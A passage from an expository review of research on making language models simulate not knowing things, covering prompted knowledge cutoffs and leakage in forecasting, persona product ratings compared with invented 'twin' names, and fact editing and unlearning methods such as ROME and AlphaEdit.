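where cos is a standard measure of how similar two embeddings are. The model succeeds if s is higher with the instruction than without it, however small the increase. A definition that still describes the video app, only more vaguely, could pass.

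Some counterfactual items have no single correct answer for someone who doesn't know what happened later. In one, the model must predict, as if it were 2021, how Nvidia's share price would do in 2023. The expected answer is gradual growth, but many sensible people in 2021 could have predicted something else.

### Recent events and overcorrection

A prompted cutoff works better when the pretend date is further before the event. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked for the exact dates of about 300 unpredictable events, such as the grounding of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, and counted only the events that a model could date without a cutoff. When explicitly told not to use later information, GPT-4o still gave the correct date in 38% of cases when the pretend date was a week before the event, 9.5% when it was a month before, and 3.5% when it was a year before. The instruction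 had much less effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave the correct date in 98%, 94% and 72% of cases.

In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), Ding, Wu and colleagues found much the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave away the date in nearly half of cases when the pretend date was one day before the event, and in 5% to 7% when it was 30 days before. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in more than 40% of cases throughout.

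A model leaks less later knowledge when told "Use only information available before" a date than when told "Assume today is" that date. The instruction also works better before the question than after it. Zhang found a similar effect of wording for facts in the prompt.

A stricter instruction can also make a model ignore information it was allowed to use. Liu and colleagues had models predict share prices one year after the pretend date. When the prompt only asked GPT-4o to assume the earlier date, 87% of its predictions were suspiciously close to the real price. When the prompt also forbade later information, this fell to 7%, but the average distance from human analysts' predictions rose from 72 to 491 dollars. GPT-4o had stopped using the later price and apparently also much of what an investor could have known at the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly avoided this problem. Its suspiciously close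 predictions fell from 36% to 6%, while its average distance from the analysts rose only from 78 to 85 dollars.

### Simulated and true ignorance in forecasting

An instruction can change a model's answer without making the model behave like one that never learned the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by comparing forecasts under simulated and true ignorance. Nine models gave probabilities for resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. One group of questions resolved before April 2024, the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so every model had probably met the outcomes in training. The other group resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff. For both groups, the researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

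Li and colleagues give the number of questions as 470 in their description of the data and 477 in the abstract they posted with the paper. The correct total is 477, because the table of models lists 201 older and 276 newer questions. A few models are missing two or three answers.

Li and colleagues score forecasts with the Brier score,

B = (p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

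The headline result is that the cutoff instruction leaves a 52% gap between simulated and true ignorance. This percentage is easy to misread. It does not mean that 52% of the answers leaked, or that the models forecast 52% better than they should have. It is the share of the original advantage that remains after the instruction:

share left = (B_true − B_sim) / (B_true − B_plain).

Here B_plain is the average score on older questions without a cutoff instruction, B_sim is the average score on the same questions with the instruction, and B_true is the average score on newer questions with the instruction. B_plain was about 0.11 and B_true about 0.24, so a share of 52% implies a B_sim of about 0.17. The instruction made the models' forecasts worse on events whose outcome they knew, as it should, but only by about half as much as true ignorance would have.

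The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events such as elections are harder to suppress. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding of more leakage where models remembered events better.

### Were the newer questions harder?

The 52% figure depends on the two groups of questions being equally difficult. If the newer questions were harder, the models would score worse on them even when simulating ignorance perfectly.

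Li and colleagues first checked this with human forecasts from the first two weeks after each question opened. People scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011. They compare this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, but that seems to be the gap without the instruction. With the instruction, the gaps reported elsewhere in the paper average about 0.07, which is still more than six times the human difference.

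However, the human check doesn't account for how much further ahead the models had to forecast on the newer questions. People made each forecast with the news available when the question opened, but the models were always told to answer as if it were 1 January 2023. The older questions were at most about 15 months after that date, and the newer ones were at least two years after it. For this reason alone, a model that followed the instruction perfectly would probably do worse on the newer questions.

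A second check avoids the problem by giving two models the same questions. Questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024 came after GPT-5.1's cutoff of September 2024 but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's, which the paper lists as December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions where neither model could know the outcome, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so better general forecasting doesn't explain its lead. Each model's scores also got abruptly worse around its own cutoff rather than at a shared date.

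The leak is therefore very likely real, but its size is less certain. The greater distance to the newer questions may inflate the 52%. But models in the true-ignorance condition lack only the outcome. They still have news from 2023 and 2024 that they were instructed to ignore, and when it leaks into their forecasts on the newer questions, it improves them and makes the gap look smaller. In one of these forecasts, about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a report from 25 November 2024.

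Reading a model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal the leak, because the model can use its knowledge of later events without mentioning them. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the reasoning for references to anything after the pretend date, and its labels matched human annotators' on 94% of a sample of 36. At least 98% of the reasoning on older questions contained no such references, yet the forecasts were still too good.

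### Does reasoning help or hurt?

The two studies reached opposite results for reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering. On the counterfactual set, Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 70% to 72% of items, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 48% to 53%, and GPT-4o on 14% to 20%. In Li and colleagues' forecasting study, the three reasoning-optimised models simulated ignorance less well than the other six, with an average gap between simulated and true ignorance of 0.086, compared with 0.064. When the prompt asked for written reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067.

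The tasks may explain part of this. The Olympics question depends on one later event with a known date, and a model that thinks for longer has more chance to notice it and switch to the other answer. A forecasting question has no such event. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a rough base rate of 10% to 20% and settled on 4%. The model may have lowered its estimate because it remembered that there was no ceasefire, but a well-informed person in January 2023 could also have said 4%, so neither the model nor a reader can find the leak by checking a date. The scoring also differs. Gao and colleagues record only whether the answer changed, whereas the Brier score also reflects small shifts in probability.

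Longer reasoning isn't enough by itself, though. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to think step by step on direct and indirect questions. This raised Llama-3.3-70B's success from 72% to 82% on questions about whether a named historical event had ever occurred, but it cut GPT-4o's rate of correct answers on the counterfactual set from 50.5% to 25.1%. The researchers suggest that the extra steps bring up later facts, which the model then uses. If so, R1 and o3 must do more than write out steps, perhaps checking whether the facts they bring up are allowed.

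The evidence that reasoning models are worse at forecasting under a cutoff is also weak. The difference between the groups is only 0.02 to 0.03 on the Brier scale, and a model that remembers more outcomes can have a larger gap even if it suppresses the same share of what it knows. The grouping is also doubtful, because Li and colleagues count two gpt-oss models as non-reasoning although OpenAI released them as reasoning models. Gao and colleagues found a much larger difference between R1 and V3, which are closely matched. The most likely reading is that reasoning models are better at tracing an answer back to a specific later event but still leak later knowledge when there is no such event to trace. This is a guess, because neither study ran the same models on both tasks.

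### Recalling the cutoff before answering

Asai and colleagues tried to get the benefit of an intermediate step without the long reasoning that brings up later facts. They added two short tasks to the cutoff instruction:

1. In self-recall, the model writes one sentence stating its cutoff and what it may not use.
2. In question-recall, it writes one sentence about facts relevant to the question, with their years, or states that nothing notable happened before the cutoff.
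3. It then gives its answer.

The table shows the percentage of counterfactual items on which each model chose the answer that fits the pretend date. This measure is stricter than counting changed answers, because each item has four options and a model can switch from one wrong answer to another.

| Model | Cutoff instruction only | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-recall, then question-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
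| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

The gains were smaller on the factual and semantic sets. On the factual set, the combination raised Llama-3.3-70B from 68% to 80% and GPT-4o from 65% to 74%, but gpt-oss-120b fell from 81% to 79%. Success on the semantic set rose by less than 5 percentage points for every model.

Only the comparisons within this study are informative, because the absolute rates depend heavily on the set-up. With the same cutoff instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 57% of counterfactual items in this study and 14% in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Asai and colleagues dropped every question that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff, and they used four options where Gao and colleagues describe two. Easier questions can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o did worse on the factual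 set in this study (65%) than in Gao and colleagues' experiment (86%).

Asai and colleagues also built a new test from 900 events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. The model is given a pretend date, from the year of the event to nine years earlier, and asked whether an event of that name has ever occurred. With only the cutoff instruction, Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly 67% of the time when the pretend date was the year of the event and 75% when it was nine years earlier. The two recall steps raised its average accuracy across all pretend dates from 72% to 89.5%.

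This improvement is hard to interpret because the correct answer at every tested date is "No", so a model that always answered "No" would score 100%. The question-recall prompt may even encourage this, since it gives the model a ready-made way to answer that nothing relevant happened. To rule this out, the test would also need events from before the pretend date, for which the correct answer is "Yes". The equivalent check for a simulated customer is whether she can still describe her status bar after the prompt specifies what she doesn't know.

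### Training a model to criticise leaked answers

Another approach is to train the model to recognise leaks. Ding and colleagues argue that imitating good answers can't teach this well, because the same answer can be right for one cutoff and wrong for another. For example, "Elon Musk acquired Twitter" is acceptable with a 2023 cutoff but is a leak with a 2020 cutoff.

In their method, temporal critique fine-tuning, a stronger model, GPT-5.4, receives a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer. It explains which parts of the answer break the cutoff, then judges the answer right or wrong. A smaller model then learns to produce these critiques. During testing, the smaller model answers questions without writing a critique first, so any improvement has to carry over from judging answers to giving them.

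Ding and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on expanded versions of two of Liu and colleagues' tasks. On questions about the exact dates of events, the smaller model's leakage fell from 76.75% to 0.75%. The same model leaked in 35.5% of cases when trained to imitate good answers instead, and one that checked and revised its own answers leaked in 29.5%. The larger model's leakage fell from 69.8% to 5.8%.

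These numbers probably overstate what the models learned. Every test question asks about an event after the pretend date, and the prompt allows "I don't know" as an answer, so a model that always gives that answer would have zero leakage. Ding and colleagues do not measure answer quality on this task because, they say, there is no correct date to give. But they could have included events from before the pretend date. Without those, we can't tell whether a model respects the cutoff or has just stopped giving dates.

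The other task, writing facts about a topic as of a given year, is more informative because it also measures accuracy. The smaller model's leakage fell from 21.8% to 14.0%, while the share of its claims supported by the earlier evidence rose from 61.7% to 66.2%. The larger model's leakage fell from 23.3% to 11.8%, and its accuracy rose from 69.5% to 73.8%. The models did not reduce leakage simply by saying less. When Ding and colleagues used critiques that checked only whether claims were true, the smaller model's leakage went back up to 22.0%, so the reduction seems to have come from the training on dates.

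GPT-5.4, with no special training, had a leakage rate of 13.3% on this task, about the same as the trained 7-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues count a claim as leaked if the latest version of a Wikipedia article supports it but the version from around the pretend date does not. Wikipedia's editors sometimes add old facts late, so some of the remaining leaks may be false alarms.

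## Ratings by personas told that they have never heard of a product

An opinion can't be checked against recorded dates and outcomes, as a model's answers could be in the studies of prompted cutoffs. Suppose a market researcher asks a simulated shopper, who is supposed never to have heard of psyllium husk, how healthy it sounds on a scale from 1 to 7, and the shopper answers 5. The model may have used what it knows about psyllium, a plant fibre sold as a supplement, or it may have guessed from the name, as a real shopper might. Real people often give opinions on things they know nothing about. The political scientist George Bishop once asked people whether the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed, and a third gave a firm opinion, according to a *Vanity Fair* story summarised by the University of Cincinnati (2019).

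Companies already use simulated shoppers to rate products. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes a test on 57 surveys about personal-care product concepts, with 9,300 human responses. The simulated rankings by purchase intent matched the human rankings about 90% as well as a second survey of people would be expected to. Little information about an unlaunched product can leak into the model's answers, so leakage is a bigger concern in surveys about existing products that some customers have never heard of.

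*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee et al.) compares each rating with the same persona's rating of something that doesn't exist. This comparison is useful because asking the shopper whether she knows the product may not reveal the problem. The same model writes her answer, and it may give the expected "no" even if it can't keep its knowledge out of the rating.

### Invented items in psychology

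Psychologists have long put invented items into questionnaires to find people who exaggerate their knowledge. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) trace the idea to a 1972 consumer survey that asked people how familiar they were with a list of items that did not exist. Their own questionnaire has 150 names and terms, from historical events to consumer products, including 30 plausible inventions called foils. Respondents rate each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well).

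Someone who claims to know many real items may be knowledgeable or may just say yes a lot. The foils help to separate the two. If H is the share of real items a respondent claims to know and A is the share of foils, accuracy is

d′ = z(H) − z(A),

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The tendency to say yes corresponds to the average of z(H) and z(A). Among 137 students, the overall rates of claiming at least some familiarity were 44% and 25%. For a respondent with exactly those rates, d′ is 0.52. Someone who claimed a quarter of both would score zero.

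Researchers disagree about what claiming to know invented items reveals about a person. In Paulhus and colleagues' studies, narcissistic students over-claimed more, and students over-claimed less when warned that some items were invented. *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?* (2016) found that bias scores in a large community sample were mostly related to careless answering. This dispute doesn't affect Lee and colleagues' method much, because they use invented items only as a baseline to subtract. Giving the questionnaire directly to a model is less useful. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), a GPT model scored perfectly on its first two attempts, which left nothing to measure.

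### Real items and their twins

Lee and colleagues chose obscure but real items from six domains: supplements, skincare, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. One person labelled the items favourable or unfavourable according to their documented records, leaving out any whose record was mixed. The researchers then paired each item with a twin, an invented name of similar form that suggests the same sort of thing, such as "Psyllyer humb" for "Psyllium husk".

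Zhang's twin scenes swap one hidden fact for another, but here the twin has no facts attached to it. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) uses invented entities because nobody has written about them, so no model can have learned anything about them.

The 1,158 candidate twins came from a language model outside the families under test and a program that generates nonsense words. The researchers discarded 697 because at least one of the models under test responded that it recognised the name. They drew 178 twins from the remaining 461, 88 for favourable items and 90 for unfavourable ones. Another 14 items dropped out because screening had eliminated all their candidates.

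The experiment used five endpoints, meaning models offered through a commercial interface: three versions of GPT-5.6 and two of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each domain had three personas with little relevant knowledge, an expert persona and a control condition with no persona. Lee and colleagues had three ways of establishing that a low-knowledge persona did not know an item:

- The persona said so when asked before the rating.
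- The persona said so when asked after the rating.
- The prompt stated that the persona had never heard of that particular item.

In total there were 145,560 trials, of which 453 gave no usable rating. The result of interest is the average of

rating of the real item − rating of its twin,

calculated separately for favourable items (d_pos) and unfavourable ones (d_neg). A shopper who has never heard of psyllium husk knows as little about it as about psyllyer humb. If the two names are well matched, her average difference should be zero. The twin thus stands in for M₋f, the unavailable model that never learned the fact.

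### Denying knowledge and still using it

When the prompt only described a person with little knowledge, the personas claimed to recognise 14.3% of favourable items, 4.9% of unfavourable ones and none of the twins. Some of these claims are reasonable, because a person can know little about supplements and still have heard of psyllium husk. Lee and colleagues excluded trials with a claim of recognition from the estimates that rely on the persona's own denial. When the prompt stated that the persona had never heard of the item, the personas made no such claims. In a separate test with 24 real items, they claimed to know none of them in 96 questions at each of two endpoints.

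Personas told that they had never heard of a product still rated favourable items 0.324 points above their twins (95% interval 0.243 to 0.407). The gap was 0.391 when personas denied having heard of the product before rating it and 0.467 when they denied it afterwards. Of the 88 favourable items, 72 scored above their twins, and removing the ten with the largest gaps still left a gap of 0.229, so a few unusual items don't explain the effect. All five endpoints showed it, from 0.188 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.407 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

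The low-knowledge personas suppress most of the effect of what the models know. In the trials that asked about knowledge after the rating, they gave the twins of favourable items an average of 3.37 and the real items 3.89, while expert personas gave the real items 5.51. By this rough measure, about a quarter of the effect of full knowledge remained (0.52 of 2.14 points). But in a survey that compares similar products, a few tenths of a point could change which one gets the highest rating.

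The persona's "no" is weak evidence, partly because the prompt has just supplied the answer. Models' descriptions of their own behaviour are also unreliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' questionnaire answers about habits such as refusing too often with human ratings of the models' behaviour, and found an average correlation of only 0.09. Asking repeatedly doesn't help either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' answers about themselves were very stable, but that the answers described other models about as well as the model that gave them.

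These studies concern a model's own traits, and a character's knowledge may be different. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) treats self-reports as linked to behaviour only in some cases, and examines whether the link is stronger when a model answers the questionnaire and does the task in the same session. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the persona denied having heard of the product and rated it in the same trial, and there was still a gap between the denial and the rating.

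### An average near zero that hides two effects

The results by domain show that damaging facts do leak, even though the pooled difference for unfavourable items was only +0.077, with an interval from −0.057 to +0.204. The domain results all used the explicit statement of ignorance. F and S, in the last two columns, are components that Lee and colleagues calculate from the differences.

| Domain | d_pos | d_neg | F | S |
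|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 | +0.176 | +0.329 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 | +0.238 | +0.077 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 | +0.256 | +0.072 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |
| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 | +0.148 | −0.096 |

For household chemicals, the question was how safe the product is for use around the home, which is what the unfavourable record is about. Personas told that they had never heard of a hazardous chemical rated it less safe than its twin. For brands, the question was how likely the persona would be to buy from the company. On this question, even companies with a bad record scored higher than names that belong to no company.

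Lee and colleagues grouped the domains by how directly the question asks about the documented facts. The effect was −0.359 for household chemicals and food additives combined and +0.438 for brands and civic organisations, and neither interval includes zero. The two effects nearly cancel when averaged, so a survey could match human averages overall while its ratings on individual questions are off in opposite directions.

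### Familiarity and content

There are two ways a real item could get a different rating from its twin. The model may register that the name belongs to something real, which might raise the rating whatever the facts are. It may also use the facts themselves, which should raise ratings of favourable items and lower those of unfavourable ones. Lee and colleagues try to separate the two with a symmetric component F and a valence-sensitive component S (valence means whether the facts are good or bad):

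F = (d_pos + d_neg) / 2

S = (d_pos − d_neg) / 2

For household chemicals, the two differences, d_pos and d_neg, add up to −0.280, and F is half of that, −0.140. Subtracting d_neg from d_pos gives 0.850, and S is half of that, +0.425. S is also the larger component for food additives, while F is larger in the other four domains.

F measures familiarity and S measures content only if the two effects add up, familiarity raises the ratings of favourable and unfavourable items equally, and good and bad facts have equally strong effects in opposite directions. The last condition probably fails for household chemicals, because a documented hazard could easily affect a safety rating more than a clean record does. For example, if familiarity added 0.1 points to every rating, good facts added another 0.185 and bad facts subtracted 0.665, the differences would be exactly those observed, and F would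 be −0.140 even though familiarity raised every rating. The second condition is also doubtful, since the personas claimed to recognise favourable items about three times as often as unfavourable ones.

Some independent evidence suggests that models can register whether a name is familiar separately from what they know about it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals in two small Gemma 2 models that were active almost only for names the model could recall facts about, and others that were active almost only for names it couldn't. The smaller model declined nearly every question about the named entity when the researchers strengthened its "unknown" signal. A familiarity signal could raise a real brand's rating even if the model used nothing it knows about the company. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody has looked for such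 signals in the models that Lee and colleagues tested.

### Could the names explain the gap?

The twins may differ from the real names in ways that would affect an ignorant person too. The English word "husk" suggests grain and fibre and "humb" does not, so a shopper who has never heard of psyllium might prefer the real name. The twins also hint at whether an item is good or bad. With no persona, models rated the twins of favourable items 0.791 points above the twins of unfavourable ones, although none of the twins exist. If the hint is stronger in the real name, some of the gap between real names and twins is not leakage. If models associate the twin with the original, subtracting the twin's rating removes some leakage. Lee and colleagues cannot tell which effect is larger.

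In studies of people, names alone can shift ratings by this much, but the effect depends on which names the experimenter picks. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, had students rate invented food additives for harm on a seven-point scale. Names that were hard to pronounce, such as Hnegripitrom, averaged 4.12, and easier ones, such as Magnalroxate, averaged 3.70. In a second group, the averages were 4.76 and 3.68. *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* reproduced the effect with the original names but, in most of its tests, not with new ones. In Bahnik's (2015) poster on the same work, harder names seemed more novel to people even when they didn't seem more harmful.

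Lee and colleagues made only one twin for each item, so the result for any single pair may depend on a peculiarity of one invented string. These peculiarities should mostly average out across 88 pairs, but they matter more within a domain, where each average covers only 10 to 16 pairs. Averaging also can't remove a consistent difference between real and invented names. There may be one, because in the full set of names, the number of tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text) distinguished real from invented names slightly better than Lee and colleagues had intended.

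Screening the twins with the models under test may have made this worse. The screening discarded any name that seemed familiar to one of the models, which removed 60% of the candidates. The surviving twins may therefore be unusually strange to those models, and a real item would look familiar by comparison. However, when the twins were ranked by plausibility, the gap for favourable items stayed positive in every quarter, between 0.290 and 0.699. Screening with other models would be a better test.

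The reversal for unfavourable items is less certain than the main result. Lee and colleagues chose the grouping after seeing the pooled average. Each domain also had its own kind of question, so either the items or the question could have caused the reversal. It appears under all three ways of establishing ignorance, but these use the same items, so they aren't independent confirmation. The result for unfavourable items also depends heavily on the 16 household chemicals, because the interval for food additives includes zero. Asking about both safety and willingness to buy for the same items would show whether the question matters.

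The study included no people who had never heard of the items. The gap is therefore evidence about how closely the personas matched their specification, but its relation to human ratings is unknown.

Telling these five endpoints that a persona has never heard of an item doesn't make them rate it like an unknown name. Stored knowledge is a likely cause. The models clearly have it, since their expert personas rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones. It is still unclear how much of the gap comes from the names themselves. Testing brands founded after a model's knowledge cutoff could show this, because their names are real but unknown to the model.

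### Using twins in a survey

A survey designer can run this check without access to a model's weights. The designer would invent several twins for each real item, screen them with models other than those playing the respondents, and have the same personas rate the real items and the twins under the same instructions. The designer should average the differences between real items and their twins separately for each type of question, and separately for items with good and bad records. Lee and colleagues recommend reading the results by question type because opposite effects can cancel out in a pooled average.

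The check needs a fair number of items. With 88 pairs, the 95% interval extended about 0.08 points either side of the average, but about 0.2 points for the favourable household chemicals. In a survey about a single product, extra twins would reduce the noise from the invented names, but not the effect of the real name's peculiarities.

A large gap is a reason to distrust the ratings for that type of question. Subtracting the gap from the ratings would be a mistake, because part of it may come from a reaction to the name that real people would also have. A small gap isn't enough to trust the ratings either, since the simulated shoppers could be wrong for other reasons. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) require human data on the specific question before trusting a simulated panel, and point out that a panel can match the overall average while reversing the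 pattern among subgroups. For leakage, the most useful human data would be ratings of both the real name and its twins by people who have never heard of the product.

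## Editing and unlearning facts in the weights

Instructions don't remove a model's stored knowledge, and the product ratings suggest that some of it still affects the answers. A builder who has the model's weights can try to change the knowledge itself, by editing a fact to replace it with a different one or by unlearning it. Most developers of commercial models don't release the weights, so experiments on these methods use fairly small open-weight models.

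### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), and much of the work on editing builds on it. The paper represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, written (s, r, o), for example (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit replaces the object o with a new one, o*, such as Paris.

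To find out where a model stores such facts, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times on each of 1,000 statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name in a middle layer brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, so ROME makes its change there.

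ROME treats one matrix W in that part of the layer as a memory of keys and values. A key k is a vector that represents a subject, and the value v = Wk is a vector that carries what the model recalls about the subject. The edited matrix Ŵ has to return the new value v* for the edited subject's key k*, while fitting the existing keys and values as closely as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*.

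The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*].

- K and V are matrices whose columns are the existing keys and values.
- k* is the edited subject's key, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name.
- v* is the new value. A search finds a vector that makes the model complete the sentence with o*, while leaving its completion of "Space Needle is a" almost unchanged.
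- C = KKᵀ describes which directions are common among the keys. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text.
- Λ is a vector proportional to the difference between the new value and the one W returns now.
- ᵀ turns a column vector into a row vector.

The added term is one column vector times one row vector, which is what "rank-one" means. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by

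(v* − Wk*) × [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk] / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*].

The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and close to 0 for keys that have little in common with it, so most other facts stay the same. A subject with a fraction of 0.2 would get a fifth of the change.

On a test with 10,000 statements, models edited with ROME gave the new object 99.8% of the time, but this figure only covers the statements that the edits targeted.

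### A substitute belief and what follows from it

Editing replaces a fact in the model with a false one rather than removing it. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris answers "Paris", whereas someone who had never heard of the Space Needle would guess or ask what it is. Editing therefore suits simulating a user with a false belief, such as the phone customer who mistakes the access point name for her home Wi-Fi network.

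The old fact can also survive in other forms. ROME's change takes effect when the subject's name produces the key k*, so it works in only one direction. If the assistant describes the setting that connects a phone to the operator's gateway without naming it, the edited model playing the customer may still supply the term "access point name". Editing the definition also leaves many related facts in the model unchanged, such as that a wrong access point name stops mobile data but not Wi-Fi.

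*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) studies the ripple effect of an edit, which is the set of all facts that the model needs to add, change or delete to fit the new one. If a model learns that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami and no longer for Paris Saint-Germain, its answers about his league and country of residence should change too. Adding a sibling for the musician Prince has a small ripple effect, while moving Rome from Italy to France has a very large one.

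Cohen and colleagues test facts within two steps of the edit. The criteria are easiest to see in their example, in which the edit gives Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

- *Logical generalisation*: Prince should now be Carminowe's sibling as well.
- *Compositionality I*: a question about the professions of Prince's siblings should take Carminowe into account.
- *Compositionality II*: so should a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
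- *Subject aliasing*: the edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- *Preservation*: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister.
- *Relation specificity*: Prince's mother should stay the same.

They built a test of 5,000 edits based on these criteria and ran three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the criteria. Larger models handled the consequences better, and edits to facts about well-known subjects caused more logical errors. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

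The best scores came from a much simpler method, stating the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights alone. A builder who wants to simulate a customer with a false belief might therefore do better to write the belief into the customer's description than to edit it into the model. However, the test checks only whether the model's answers follow from the new fact, not whether the true fact still influences an open-ended conversation, which is the usual problem with prompts.

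The six criteria also assume that people's beliefs are perfectly consistent, which they aren't. A real customer who thinks the access point name is her Wi-Fi network may never notice that the assistant's instructions make no sense if she is right. An edit with complete ripple effects would make the simulated customer more logical than the real one, but if some effects were missing, she would still have some of a technician's knowledge. The description of the customer would have to state which conclusions she has drawn from her mistake, and most descriptions contain much less than that.

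### Editing a fact into "I don't know"

An editor can also choose a refusal as the new object. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, define the edited model f* by

f*(x) = a statement such as "I don't know" if x is a question to forget,

f*(x) = f(x) for every other question,

where f is the original model. Their reason for this target is that a model which had never seen the information would normally say so, at least if its developers trained it as an assistant.

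The paper compared five editing methods with four standard unlearning methods. One test used questions about real authors and world facts that the models had learned in their original training, and the models had to forget the answers to 40 of them. The table gives some results for Llama2-7B. Each number is the average share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. Before any editing or unlearning, this average was 0.82.

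| Method | Facts to forget | Same facts, reworded questions | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (editing) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GRACE (editing) | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference (unlearning) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO (unlearning) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

ROME's low score on the facts to forget is misleading, because forty separate edits had changed the weights so much that the model no longer answered anything correctly. Performance recovered when Li and colleagues merged every five questions into one edit with a single refusal as its target. Merging works for forgetting because many questions can share the answer "I don't know", but it can't be used when each fact needs its own new object.

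AlphaEdit, a later method that limits how far an edit disturbs other stored facts, has the best balance between forgetting and keeping facts in this table. Li and colleagues consider it and WISE strong all round, but both methods' results vary considerably with the model and the facts. On Mistral-7B, WISE lowered the score on facts to forget to 0.05, but it also lowered the score on facts to keep to 0.13. In a second test, the models had to forget facts from invented contracts that the researchers had just taught them. AlphaEdit left the score on facts to keep at 0.25 in one model and 0.12 in the other. Editing seems to work better on knowledge from a model's original training, which is the knowledge a builder of simulated users needs to remove.

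Some refusals were strange, such as the stray words that AlphaEdit's model produced instead of an answer. Li and colleagues improved the refusals by having the model write one for each question before the edit, which mentioned the question's subject and served as the edit's target. Twenty people rated the resulting models' answers. The tailored targets made answers fit the questions better for both WISE and AlphaEdit. They also made AlphaEdit's answers more trustworthy, but WISE's slightly less so.

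These are good qualities in an assistant that has to decline a question, but a confused customer would not name the gap in her knowledge so precisely. "My what?" could presumably be used as the target reply, but the experiments did not include replies of that kind. A fixed refusal also covers only direct questions, not how the customer describes her symptoms or whether she follows bad advice.

### Forgetting some things while keeping others

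Unlearning starts from a stricter goal than a refusal. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define exact unlearning as producing a model with the same distribution as M₋f, the one trained without the data in question. Since M₋f is rarely available, most methods change the existing weights step by step to lower a combined score:

J(θ) = λ_f L_f(θ) + λ_r L_r(θ) + γΩ(θ, θ₀).

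θ stands for the weights during unlearning and θ₀ for the original weights. L_f is the forgetting term, which is high while the model still shows the unwanted knowledge. L_r is the retention term, which is high when the model does badly on material it should keep. Ω is an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights. λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts.

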